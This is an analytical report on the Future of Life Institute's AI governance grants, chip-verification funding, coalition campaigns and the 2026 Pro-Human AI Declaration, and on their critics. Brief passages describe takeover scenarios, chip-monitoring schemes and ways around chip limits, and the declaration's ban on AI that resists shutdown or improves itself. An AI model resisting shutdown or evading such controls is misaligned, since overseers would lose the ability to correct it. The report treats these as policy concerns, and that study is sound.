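The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* describes Belfield's original idea as an inspection agency and an international scientific project that reinforce each other. By the time he finished, he had four institutions, and the United States and its allies would run the scientific project. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, builds them up in this order:

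- **National rules.** Companies tell their government before they start a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Later they would need a risk assessment, and eventually the regulator's approval.
- **An inspection agency.** An International AI Agency, modelled on the UN's nuclear inspectors, checks that each country's rules are good enough and that the country enforces them.
- **A chip agreement.** Only countries that pass these checks may import the most advanced AI chips. This copies the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives countries access to civilian nuclear technology if they forgo the bomb.
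- **A joint project.** The US, its allies and their companies carry out the largest training runs together in secure facilities.

National regulators would also watch for secret training runs. They could send a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips in a data centre and time the answers. A chip busy with an undeclared job would return its answer late, which would show regulators that it was in use but not what it was computing.

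Belfield's plan relies on access to AI chips as the reward for obeying the rules. He points out that fewer companies control the supply of AI chips than of nuclear equipment. Each item on the international control list for nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Countries that cannot make these chips would have a strong reason to join.

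China has a much weaker reason, because US export controls already deny it the best American chips and it is developing its own. That matters a great deal for a plan to prevent a US–China race. Belfield puts agreements with adversaries in the fifth and last phase of the joint project, after the allies have tested it, enlarged it and absorbed competing projects. He argues that an allied project would be more peaceful and less adversarial than one run by a single country or by large technology companies, but China might not see much difference.

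Belfield's plan therefore has a lot in common with Amodei's, in which democracies build up a lead together and then bargain with their rivals. Tegmark attacked that idea within weeks of the date on Belfield's paper. The grant shows that FLI chose these grantees for their ideas about governance and did not exclude people whose plans came close to the competition-first view, though an unrestricted $15,000 is hardly an endorsement of Belfield's plan.

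Like Aguirre's caps, the plan works only as long as powerful AI needs enormous amounts of computing. Belfield expected that by 2030 a company could carry out a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's. It would use tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people, and would be impossible to hide. He accepted that his case would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the computing needed, or if developers learned to spread training over many smaller sites.

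### Christoph's world organisation

*Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes a UN organisation that would include China from the beginning and that any country could join. A general assembly would set its direction and a smaller executive council would enforce policy, with separate boards for science and ethics.

The organisation would first enforce a worldwide moratorium on unauthorised AGI, then pool its members' money and researchers to build AGI jointly. The Future of Life Institute's *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* adds that the leading AI powers would have guaranteed seats on the council, like the permanent members of the UN Security Council. According to the fuller summary that Granted AI reproduces, the joint project might absorb OpenAI and DeepMind, and "rogue"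 projects would face severe sanctions. Finally, the organisation would control how countries use the finished system and share out the benefits.

This proposal is much closer to FLI's stance than Belfield's plan is, because it stops the race first and gives the US and China the same status. The guaranteed seats are a sensible way to attract both countries. But if those seats came with a veto, as permanent seats on the Security Council do, the two countries the moratorium most needs to restrain could each block action against themselves.

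Christoph's definition of AGI has a serious technical problem. He wants the organisation to watch for computers faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and training runs of more than 1,000 petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day:

10¹⁵ × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

A thousand of them make about 8.6 × 10²² FLOP. GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Belfield's figures, over 200 times as much. A computer running at Christoph's speed threshold would pass his other threshold in one day. These thresholds would have covered many ordinary chatbots already on sale in 2024, although he says they separate AGI from narrower systems. Governments would have to raise them a long way before the moratorium applied specifically to AGI.

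He expects the organisation to take five to seven years to become fully operational, so it would not be ready until around 2030 even if countries had started negotiating immediately. The moratorium would need to begin much sooner to stop a race already under way.

### AI for particular problems

FLI also gave ten researchers $15,000 each to study how AI affects poverty, health, energy and climate change. Each researcher chose a target from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, assessed how much AI had helped or hindered it so far, and predicted AI's effect on it by 2030.

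Of the ten winning projects, four are about health, three about poverty or jobs, and three about climate change. Two of the health projects, in South Africa and Kenya, are about maternal deaths or maternal care. None of the ten is mainly about energy, although FLI had invited energy proposals. Seven of the winners work in Africa, India or Colombia, and most of the applications came from the Global South.

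FLI did have the race to build AGI in mind. Jones wrote that promises to "eliminate poverty" or "cure diseases" help drive companies to build ever more powerful systems, although nobody knows what kind of AI would deliver those benefits. If fairly narrow systems can deliver most of them, companies have a weaker excuse for building AGI. When the winners were announced, Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures programme, said that systems for specific problems could already achieve many of the benefits people expect from AI. Tegmark made a similar case for tool AI later in the year.

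The projects can test only part of that claim. A study of maternal care in Kenya can show whether a particular AI tool helps there now, but not how much more AGI would help. People who want AGI for medicine are mostly thinking of future discoveries.

### Concentrated power

In the same year FLI offered up to $4 million for projects to stop AI from concentrating power. In *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, FLI says that AI development without rules is on course to give most power to a very small number of organisations and people. FLI uses "power" to mean control of money and resources, of what people read and see, or of government, and it expects these kinds of control to occur together.

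FLI describes three ways this could end. A government might use AI to watch its citizens and manipulate public debate until democracy collapses. A few companies might become more powerful than elected governments while most people lose their economic value. Or humans might no longer be in charge, because an AI that can run much of the economy for its owners could also run it without them.

FLI's reasoning in this call applies directly to a race between countries, although FLI does not discuss China there. The main prize in such a race is the power that FLI wants nobody to have. The more power each side expects the winner to get, the more it fears losing, and the harder it is for either to stop. Aschenbrenner also fears a dictator with superintelligence, but he concludes that America must win. FLI answers that an American company or government with that much power would also be dangerous,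 so winning would not solve the problem.

FLI did not want applicants to spread powerful AI as widely as possible either. It argued that open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, is not a complete answer, because open-source software had not stopped the big technology companies from growing and often benefits the best-resourced organisations most. FLI would probably turn down projects that dismissed the speed of AI progress or the need for safety, or that treated wide access as the same thing as democracy. It suggested publicly controlled AI, assistants loyal to their users rather than to a company, and new ways to share income if human labour loses its value.

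Thirteen projects received grants. FLI expected to give each between $100,000 and $500,000, but the Future of Life Institute's *OpenMined Foundation* (2025) records a grant of $1,661,750, the largest. If FLI kept to its $4 million budget, OpenMined received more than 40% of it.

OpenMined is building a system that lets news organisations and research institutions sell AI companies the use of their data without handing it over. The owner keeps the data on its own computers, processes each company's query there in return for payment, and can refuse any use it dislikes. This could give publishers more bargaining power than they have now, when they mostly sue AI companies or block them. It would probably do little to slow an AGI race, and a government determined to win one could take the data it needed without paying.

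FLI gave much less to the other projects whose grants are known. It gave the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* $315,975 for articles on how AI developers gain influence over politics, information and the military (Future of Life Institute, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2025). It gave $80,300 to Formation Research, a group that studies "lock-in", when a power structure becomes so stable that nobody can change it for a very long time (Future of Life Institute, *Formation Research*). The group planned to forecast how likely different kinds of lock-in are and to develop tests for the risk that AI systems contribute to them.

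Several other projects investigate or measure who has power over AI:

- CalMatters and The Markup, two American newsrooms, would map who controls AI development and extend a database that tracks AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions.
- One team would create an index of how AI helps governments become more authoritarian, including governments in established democracies.
- Another would review laws on mass surveillance and emergency powers to find weaknesses that a government with AI could exploit.

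Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, would test defences against AI-driven manipulation in simulated online discussions. The Center for AI Safety would run its own call for research on open models whose safeguards are hard to remove. That grant addresses a difficulty in FLI's position, because releasing models openly weakens the largest companies but also lets anyone remove the safeguards.

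The project most relevant to competition between countries comes from the Institute for Security and Technology and the Institute for Law & AI. They would advise American agencies on how to weigh national security in antitrust cases against AI companies. These companies can argue that breaking them up would help China, so the agencies need a way to judge when that is true.

By contrast, FLI's grants for global institutions funded work on centralizing control of AGI. Christoph and Bullock would each put one AGI under a single world body, which would concentrate more power than any company has now. FLI recognized this problem and asked applicants to the institutions call how they would keep such a body accountable and prevent one bloc of countries from capturing it. FLI funded research on both spreading power out and placing it under joint control, without choosing between them.

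FLI also wrote in the power concentration call that it might pay grantees directly or through "one of its donor advised funds", so it had more than one such fund.

### Chips that can prove what they did

Limits on AI are of little use if a country can break them in secret. In the second half of 2024, FLI put $1 million into research on AI chips that could show that their owners are obeying a rule. It did so through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-recommendation process that Tallinn and other donors use.

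The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls the technology "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs. According to its *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), Tallinn gave $2.7 million to the round, FLI $1 million and Blake Borgeson $0.4 million.

| Recipient | FLI | Tallinn | Borgeson |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Southern California | 493 | 0 | 19 |
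| Oregon State University | 254 | 0 | 17 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | 209 | 0 | 24 |
| Mila | 23 | 0 | 6 |
| Center for AI Safety | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| Earendil (two projects) | 0 | 1,229 | 113 |
| Amodo Design | 0 | 1,094 | 135 |
| TamperSec | 0 | 376 | 85 |

FLI funded the universities and nonprofits on the list and Tallinn funded the companies, probably because a US charity needs much less paperwork to pay another charity than to pay a business.

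Four people assessed the applications. Each estimated how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant, and each funder decided how far to trust each assessor. Software turned these judgements into suggested grants, which the funders could still change. One assessor, Richard Mallah, is FLI's principal AI safety strategist. With Tallinn on FLI's board as well, people connected to FLI had a large say over the whole $4.1 million.

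*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding the guarantees to AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large models. A shorter *Memo* (2024) on the same design justifies this on the grounds that governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they can be sure that no serious developer could get away with ignoring them.

Some everyday chips already restrict what their owners can do with them. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a post on an effective altruism forum, gives two examples. iPhones are designed to block apps from outside Apple's store, and Nvidia slowed some of its graphics chips when people used them to mine cryptocurrency. But hobbyists have unlocked many iPhones, and miners found ways around Nvidia's limit. A government that wanted to cheat on a treaty would have far more money and expertise than either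 group.

Another funder, Longview Philanthropy, issued a similar call, the *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which describes three functions that such chips could have. A treaty would need all three. Suppose, for example, that the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP for any one model, and a developer has 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second.

Each chip counts its own operations and signs the count with a secret key so that nobody can alter it. After about 116 days of work, each chip's count reaches 10²², for a total of 10²⁷ across 100,000 chips. The counts are the same whether the developer trained ten models on 10,000 chips each, with every model exactly at the limit, or one model on all 100,000, at ten times the limit.

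The chips must therefore also record how many others they were connected to and how much data they exchanged. Chips training one large model must communicate constantly and very fast, so these records would distinguish ten separate groups of chips from one big one. Longview calls this interconnect verification.

The developer could still cheat by training a model up to the limit on one group of chips, then continuing on another. To prevent this, a chip could sign a short digital fingerprint of the model at the beginning and end of each job. If the fingerprint at the end of one job matches the one at the start of another, the inspector knows to count both jobs toward the same limit. This is a form of workload attestation, which lets a developer prove what its chips did without revealing the model.

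Finally, each chip could need a renewable licence, as in Aguirre's plan. A developer that refused to show its records would get no new licence, and its chips would slow down. Inspectors could then enforce the limit without seizing anything.

The guarantees are "flexible" because governments could change the rule without replacing the chips. That would matter for limits such as Aguirre's, which governments would probably need to lower as developers learned to do more with less computing. But chips that companies have already bought lack these functions, and a country could avoid the functions by making its own chips.

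The same technology would help the US enforce its export controls. A chip that reports its location can reveal that someone has smuggled it into China, and requiring a licence to run it would make it of limited use to a smuggler. Belfield expects inspectors to use tamper checks and location tracking for this purpose, and would build his chip agreement on the existing controls.

The difference is who issues the licences. If only the US government issues them, it could slow down the chips in a rival's data centres while its own companies carry on, which would help it win a race. Neither country could exceed the limit without the other's consent if the US and China both had to approve each licence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had this second arrangement in mind, since it wanted guarantees that are multilateral and protect privacy. But most of the engineering is the same for both, and FLI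 would have no control over which one a government chose.

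## Campaigns, broad coalitions and Buterin's break with FLI, 2024 to 2026

From 2025 FLI gave more of its money to groups that could reach voters, including trade unions, churches, parents' organisations and film-makers. It also ran its own advertising and organised a declaration that both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed. In this work FLI spoke mostly of companies racing to replace people, and hardly mentioned China. In March 2026 Buterin publicly objected to the direction FLI had taken.

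### Grants for unions, parents and protesters

FLI thought that many lawmakers already understood the dangers of AI but felt no pressure to act. These lawmakers doubted that voters cared much about the subject, and technology companies were lobbying them hard. FLI therefore offered up to $5 million, through *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, to groups that would educate and organise the public. First applications were due by 4 February 2025, and FLI planned to choose the winners that June.

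Each project could last up to three years and would normally receive between $100,000 and $500,000. FLI would initially commit only the first year's money and decide on the rest after seeing progress. It strongly preferred applicants who employed professional organisers. Applicants were asked to explain why their tactics would work on their chosen group. FLI was unlikely to fund an organisation's general running costs or anything "overly partisan". Its examples of suitable projects included large protests against "lawmaker inaction" and online campaigns with influencers.

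Fourteen projects won:

- **Workers.** One project would use an online platform called Talk to the City with labour unions, and another would mobilise unions in Germany and Greece against the misuse of AI. A third would hold a summit on AI and creative work. A fourth would train students, and workers in fields that AI is disrupting, to organise others.
- **Parents and young people.** One would look into parents' worries about how children use AI and press for new laws and company policies. Another would build a youth coalition around a bipartisan plan for AI.
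- **Religious groups.** One would produce teaching materials on AI for religious communities, and one would look for Buddhist groups willing to work on AI safety.
- **Corporate power.** One would challenge the large technology companies in Sacramento, California's capital, and one would set up an "AI Corporate Accountability Hub".
- **Superhuman AI.** One would try to prevent superintelligence and win acceptance for an international moratorium on scaling, which means training ever larger models. Two others would warn the public about very powerful systems.
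- **Diplomacy.** One would hold a dialogue between the United States, China and the European Union on the safety of military AI.

Granted AI's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* names some of the recipients. Blueprint for Free Speech won the grant for German and Greek unions, the National Association of Voice Actors won the one for the summit, and the Economic Security Project won the one for Sacramento. INHR, a small group, runs the dialogue with China.

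Only that dialogue deals directly with China, and it concerns military systems rather than AGI. The moratorium project is the closest to FLI's own position. Most of the others work on harms that are already visible, such as lost jobs and chatbots that manipulate children. FLI may have hoped that people who campaigned against those harms would also come to oppose superintelligence, but a union could win better protection for its members without taking up that cause.

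FLI also began to pay individual creators through its Digital Media Accelerator, which Granted AI lists alongside the call. The program supports people who make videos, podcasts and newsletters about AI. Applicants need an idea for reaching a new audience, and FLI prefers those who will cover AI safety regularly. Its suggested subjects include misaligned AI, job losses, extinction and the concentration of power in big technology companies.

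### A condition about violence

A funder of protest movements has less control over what its money leads to than a funder of computer scientists. The Future of Life Institute's grants page now includes a "Commitment to nonviolence". FLI "does not tolerate violence, threats, or harassment" and will not fund anyone who engages in or incites them. Grantees must also work "peacefully and lawfully" and treat others with respect.

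FLI doesn't give a date or a reason for the rule. It makes most sense for the campaign grants, since a climate modeller is unlikely to threaten an AI company's staff. People who believe a company may soon cause human extinction could convince themselves that extreme measures are justified, and one violent act by a grantee would badly damage FLI's attempt to build a broad coalition.

"Lawfully" is a stricter condition than "peacefully". Protesters who sit in the doorway of an AI company's office and refuse to leave are peaceful, but they may be trespassing. Read strictly, the condition rules out that kind of civil disobedience, which many earlier protest movements used. FLI does not explain how it would treat a grantee whose supporters broke the law without the grantee's approval.

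### Religious groups and the AGI race

FLI began working with religious groups through its Futures programme, publishing guest posts by religious thinkers and holding events for them. It then opened a separate grant competition, the *Request for Proposals on religious projects*, whose full title refers to "the challenges posed by the AGI race". Applications closed on 2 February 2026, and FLI planned to announce decisions in May.

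The call offered up to $1.5 million in total, in grants of $30,000 to $300,000. FLI wanted projects that could show results within a year because AI was developing fast. Recipients could not spend the money on lobbying, on political candidates or on advocating positions unrelated to AI.

Applicants also had to propose "red lines", uses or kinds of AI that their religion would consider totally unacceptable. FLI let each group choose its own, but gave a strong hint with an example from a letter that American evangelical leaders sent to President Trump in May 2025. The leaders supported AI tools that cure diseases and opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", which is almost exactly Tegmark's distinction between tool AI and AGI.

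FLI wrote much of the call in religious language. It asked how believers should respond to people who want to create "an AI god", and to machines that make vital decisions without a soul or a moral compass. It warned that people who reject traditional morality would hold great power over everyone else. FLI mentioned China once, saying that small and largely secular groups in the US and China control the most important systems. This presents the two countries to a religious reader more as parts of the same problem than as rivals.

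Sixteen projects won. If FLI kept to its budget, they received less than $94,000 each on average.

| Tradition | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Christian | 11 | A curriculum for pastors on the dangers of AI companions; podcasts and training from an evangelical website, The Gospel Coalition |
| Muslim | 2 | A declaration on Islamic principles for AI, from scholars across the Middle East and North Africa |
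| Christian and Muslim | 1 | Training for religious leaders in Africa |
| Hindu | 1 | A consensus statement reflecting Hinduism and Indian spirituality more broadly |
| Jewish | 1 | Teaching Reform rabbis about AI and its effects on social justice |

The project with the widest reach is probably a network of about 350 churches in more than 120 countries, which will set red lines and try to influence global rules on AI. New Polity, an American Catholic media organisation, will hold an event in Washington for Catholics who oppose "inhuman powerful AI". Most of the other projects teach clergy about AI or write ethical guidance. None of the 16 summaries mentions China or a race between countries, and few mention superintelligence.

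Unlike FLI, a church network can reach congregations in many countries at once, including some whose governments will have to vote on any global agreement. But clergy who study AI for themselves may decide that AI companions or unemployment matter more than superintelligence, and FLI would then have funded a different campaign from its own.

### The institutional grants of 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* page lists eight grants to organisations outside these competitions. FLI published the amounts of six of them in July 2026, each on its own page, such as *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* (2026).

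| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | General support | $1,950,000 |
| Institute for Family Studies | A project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" | $550,000 |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | Reporting on the AI industry's threats to society | $487,000 |
| Foresight Institute | Expanding its Existential Hope programme | $485,000 |
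| Faith Matters Foundation | Organized Intelligence, a Latter-day Saint initiative on AI | $174,000 |
| Talos Network | Fellowships that start people on AI policy careers in Europe | $129,000 |
| CARMA | General support for research and advocacy on the risks of transformative AI | Not known |
| HITRECORD | Online content about AI safety, ethics and risks | Not known |

The six known amounts total $3.8 million. That is small compared with the $26.7 million in grants FLI recorded for 2025, but FLI calls the list a selection and made many other grants through its competitions.

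The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave a professional association $3.8 million over two years, all for general support, through its *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) grant. This is a more traditional kind of grant, since the association promotes research and policy and does not organise protests. FLI also supports experts through its *Talos Network* (2026) grant, which helps people who want to work on AI policy in Europe.

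The other grants show how much FLI had broadened its choice of partners. One recipient, the Institute for Family Studies, is a conservative think tank that works on marriage, parenting and child well-being. FLI's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026) praises it for research that people across the political spectrum respect. That reputation would help FLI if it needs Republican votes for regulation.

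The Future of Life Institute's *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026) describes Organized Intelligence, which brings Latter-day Saints together to discuss what AI means for their doctrines. FLI's further support through the religious competition will help it hold a conference and start an interfaith council in Utah. The *Foresight Institute* (2026) grant continued FLI's interest in hopeful visions of the future, which FLI had supported with $1 million in 2022.

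Two of the recipients produce journalism or entertainment, so it matters who decides what they publish. FLI states that it has no editorial control over the Bureau's reporting, which is an important protection for a newsroom. But it also says that the Bureau's project aims to influence policy and regulation and to examine the relationship between governments and big technology companies. A funder can affect coverage by choosing which investigations to fund, even if it never sees a draft.

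HITRECORD, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's media company, works with popular social media creators. One of its staff describes the content as "native", an advertising term for content that looks like a creator's normal posts. An advocacy group helped pay for it, which viewers might reasonably want to know.

### The meeting in New Orleans

In January 2026 about 90 people met at a Marriott in New Orleans to agree on principles for AI. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives and progressive campaigners. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that the organisers kept the meeting so quiet that guests found out who else was coming only when they walked into the room. Nguyen puts the meeting in early January, but Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* event site gives the dates as 26–28 January.

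Tegmark had invited many of them himself, and had tried out the idea at a smaller meeting in Manhattan. FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. FLI's Emilia Javorsky told Nguyen this was deliberate, because companies tend to dominate any meeting they attend through their size and money.

By contrast, executives had helped shape FLI's Asilomar principles in 2017, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all supported them. Aguirre told Nguyen that some of these former colleagues now ran large companies competing to reach AGI first, and put shareholders ahead of safety. He thought only the US government could have restrained them, but under Trump it was backing them instead. Public pressure on the government was therefore FLI's best remaining option.

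The group agreed quickly, and at least 94% of those present approved every position in the final text. That is impressive for a group that included supporters of both Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, but FLI had chosen whom to invite, and people who think AI regulation is a mistake had little reason to come.

Aguirre opened the meeting by saying that 95% of both Democrats and Republicans want AI regulated. Tegmark had used the same percentage in October 2025 when he overstated a poll result. If Aguirre took his figure from that poll, he would have done better to cite the 73% who wanted robust regulation.

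### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which contains 33 principles under five headings, on 4 March 2026. Hardin (2026) writes in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that participants wrote it in several workshops and finished it after New Orleans.

| Heading | Principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | An off-switch for powerful systems; independent review before anyone builds a highly autonomous system that may be hard to control |
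| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No AI monopolies; no government bailouts for AI companies |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Safety tests for chatbots before release, as for drugs; labels on AI-generated content |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; a right to have personal data deleted from training sets |
| Responsibility and accountability | 7 | Legal liability for developers; criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases |

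One principle, "No Superintelligence Race", repeats FLI's October 2025 call for a conditional ban on superintelligence. Another would ban designs that allow an AI system to copy itself, resist shutdown, control weapons of mass destruction or improve itself autonomously.

The ban on self-improvement could affect AI companies sooner than the ban on superintelligence, because companies already use AI to help build its successors, while nobody agrees on when a system becomes superintelligent. Much would depend on how "autonomously" is defined. A company could argue that its system is not improving itself as long as an employee approves each change, even if that employee understands little of it.

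FLI also helps to fund research on this problem. In August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) announced an $875,000 project with FLI to develop rules and controls for AI systems that improve themselves. The project would be useful whether governments allow such systems under supervision or ban them, since they would need to define what a ban covers.

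The declaration does not mention China or any other country. FLI wrote its preamble, which describes a "race to replace" people as creators, carers and companions, and then in most jobs. This differs from an arms race. FLI worried in the pause letter that companies were competing to build something nobody could control. The declaration describes a competition between companies that harms workers, parents and children whether or not anyone loses control of AI.

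Tegmark connected the two ideas in AFP's *Left right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, where he said that superintelligence "by definition, can replace every human job". So a person who cares only about jobs has a reason to oppose it, even if they don't believe it would escape control.

FLI has a practical reason to talk this way. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, showing that the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Job losses and damage to relationships rank higher. A campaign about human extinction alone would probably have attracted few unions or parents' groups.

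### Who signed, and whom FLI pays

By 5 December 2026 the declaration had the support of 908 individuals and 313 organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the consumer group Public Citizen and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Its website invites only organisations and prominent people to endorse it and sends everyone else to a mailing list, so the total is weak evidence of how many ordinary people agree. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to lead Microsoft's AI business, also signed, although FLI had kept the industry out of the drafting.

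Some of the supporters receive money from FLI. The clearest example is the Institute for Family Studies. FLI gave it $550,000 for a project on "pro-human" AI, then listed it as a supporter and quoted it in the press release. Hardin's release does not mention the grant. Gordon-Levitt, whose company FLI funded in 2025, signed the Statement on Superintelligence that October.

The overlap was larger in New Orleans. The event site has biographies of people from at least ten organisations that FLI has funded, including Encode, the Federation of American Scientists, the Foresight Institute, HITRECORD, the Center for AI Safety and the Young People's Alliance. It also has biographies of Justin Bullock and Joshua Tan, two of the researchers FLI paid in 2024 to design global institutions.

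This doesn't mean FLI bought their support. A funder naturally gives money to people who already agree with it, and the Institute for Family Studies was working on technology and family life anyway. The teachers' union and Public Citizen have no known grants from FLI. Still, readers of the press release could have better judged how broad the coalition was if FLI had said which supporters it funded.

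The unions' support also has limits. In its own added statement, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest American federation of unions, supports "the spirit" of the principles and endorses the five headings, but doesn't mention superintelligence. It asks instead for stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a say for workers in how companies develop AI.

It also stresses that AI has limitations and cannot match the hands-on knowledge that many jobs require. FLI warns of the reverse, that AI will soon outperform people at nearly everything. The two can support the same rules today. But if a company offered unions a good agreement on jobs in return for dropping the ban on superintelligence, some of them might accept. (FLI at first told reporters that the AFL-CIO itself had signed, and Nguyen's article carries a correction.)

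### Polling and advertising

FLI polled 1,004 likely voters on the principles on 19 and 20 February 2026, according to its *New Poll* (2026). Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements. In the main result, 80% preferred to keep humans in charge through strong oversight and limits, 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI, and 10% were unsure. FLI presents this as an 8-to-1 majority for human control over speed.

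The question made that answer easy to give, because few people will say they don't want humans in charge, and neither option mentions the possible downsides of regulation, such as slower medical research or a Chinese lead in AI. Someone who told FLI they want strong oversight might answer differently if the alternative were losing to China.

The poll also found that 69% favoured prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe, compared with 64% on a similar question in FLI's October 2025 poll. The gap of five percentage points is weak evidence that support grew, because the polls used different wording and surveyed different people. In both polls, a clear majority agreed with FLI when it presented the issue as one of safety.

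FLI's advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, began on 9 February. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, wrote that it "could spend up to $8 million", starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The $8 million maximum is nearly twice what FLI gave to the six organisations on its 2024 list. FLI has not reported what it spent on the campaign.

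All five states elected a senator in November 2026. As a charity, FLI cannot support or oppose candidates, but it can tell voters that AI needs regulation while candidates are asking for their votes. This fits what FLI argued in its call for grassroots projects, that politicians will act once they believe their constituents care.

FLI also hired people for this kind of politics. Its staff in New Orleans included a chief state strategy officer, a faith liaison and an organiser who builds coalitions with unions. Around September 2026 it held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, which it called historic in its newsletter. In the newsletter, it also reported a visit to Pope Leo XIV and a new online hub for lawsuits about AI.

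It is uncertain whether money can create a movement, and one of FLI's allies doubts it. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's programme *War Room*, took part in New Orleans and supports the declaration. He told Nguyen that people can inspire a pro-human movement but not "engineer" one. Randi Weingarten, who leads the teachers' union, was more hopeful. She reasoned that lawmakers can ignore one union asking for child safety but will get nervous when other unions, churches and some of their opponents' supporters ask for the same thing.

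### Buterin's objection

On 13 March 2026, nine days after FLI released the declaration, Buterin publicly distanced himself from FLI's approach, which he contrasted with what it had proposed when he gave it the tokens. He feared that a political campaign of this kind could lead to "authoritarian and fragile" outcomes, and worried about its consequences for open-source AI and for relations between countries.

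Buterin was right that FLI had changed. Its first programme after the gift covered several dangers besides AI, and FLI was still funding nuclear winter research in 2023. But seven of its eight institutional grants in 2025 were specifically about AI, and the eighth, to the Foresight Institute, was about hopeful uses of technology in general. The plan FLI announced in 2021 did not include advertising or protest.

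Buterin's fear of authoritarian results is easiest to understand from the proposals for enforcing limits on AI. Whoever issues the renewable chip licences in Aguirre's plan could switch off other people's computers. A democratic government might use that power only against dangerous AI projects, but a later government could use it against its critics. Aguirre suggests requiring several countries to approve each licence, but this would not help if all of those countries wanted to abuse the power.

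Limits on AI can also be fragile. A worldwide ban fails if one capable country secretly breaks it, and a national law lasts only until its opponents win power. FLI's coalition has a similar weakness, because Bannon and Rice can agree that humans should control AI and still disagree completely about who should enforce this.

Open-source AI is harder to fit into FLI's position. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so strict rules for powerful systems would probably prevent the release of the most capable open models. That could increase the concentration of power that FLI opposes. The declaration condemns AI monopolies but has no principle on open models.

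Buterin would rather fund technology that protects people. Since 2023 he has argued for "d/acc", his term for speeding up inventions that favour defence over attack and don't need a central authority to control them. Better air filtering, for example, makes an engineered pandemic less deadly no matter who releases the virus, and it works without a treaty. This approach is less convincing against a superintelligence, since nobody knows which defences would hold against something much more intelligent than their designers.

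Aguirre had made FLI's case for politics to Nguyen earlier that month, arguing that the companies were moving quickly, the government was helping them, and few other forces could slow them down. Defensive technology takes years to develop and install, and FLI can't wait for it if Aguirre is right that AGI is close and uncontrollable. If AGI is further away, or easier to control, Buterin's approach has more time to work and carries less risk of giving governments powers they will misuse.

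FLI did not have to change anything in response to Buterin's objection, because his gift had no conditions and FLI gives donors no say in its policy positions. That rule protects FLI from wealthy people who might want to control it, but it also meant that Buterin, who had given nearly all its money, had no more say than any member of the public.

### Licensing, large companies and China

Melanie Mitchell, who was already concerned about groups like FLI influencing officials, has also argued that licensing AI would favour large companies. A company such as Google can easily pay for lawyers, audits and safety reports, but a start-up may not be able to. Rules meant to restrain the biggest developers could therefore protect them from competition.

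How far this is true depends on the threshold at which the rules apply. In Aguirre's 2025 plan, developers must report to a regulator once a system has used 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of what GPT-4 used. A small company that adapts an existing model would normally stay well below that. But a new company trying to catch up with OpenAI would have to exceed it, and would bear the full cost of compliance before it had much income. Governments would probably have to lower the threshold over time, which would also bring smaller companies under the rules.

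FLI answers part of this criticism in the declaration, which says that AI companies must not have "undue influence over rules that govern them". It also calls for strict liability for harm, which a large company could not avoid by completing paperwork. But these are principles rather than draft laws, and a licensing system could still help the companies that can best afford it. Mitchell's criticism is stronger against detailed requirements for many kinds of AI than against a simple ban on the most powerful ones, which would stop the leading companies first.

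In 2026 groups aligned with the AI industry made a different accusation, that the money behind AI safety campaigns would make America lose to China. It is hard to believe that most of the declaration's proposals would do this. Labels on AI-generated images, safety tests for children's chatbots and a ban on legal personhood for AI would hardly slow down the systems that matter for military or scientific power, and Chinese companies would gain little from an American rule against chatbots that encourage suicide.

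The accusation is more serious against the bans on superintelligence and self-improving AI. These would stop American companies from building the systems that people with the competition-first view think will decide the contest with China, and FLI does not make either ban conditional on China doing the same. Its answer therefore depends on Tegmark's argument that China's leaders would stop their own companies out of self-interest, which his critics gave good reasons to doubt.

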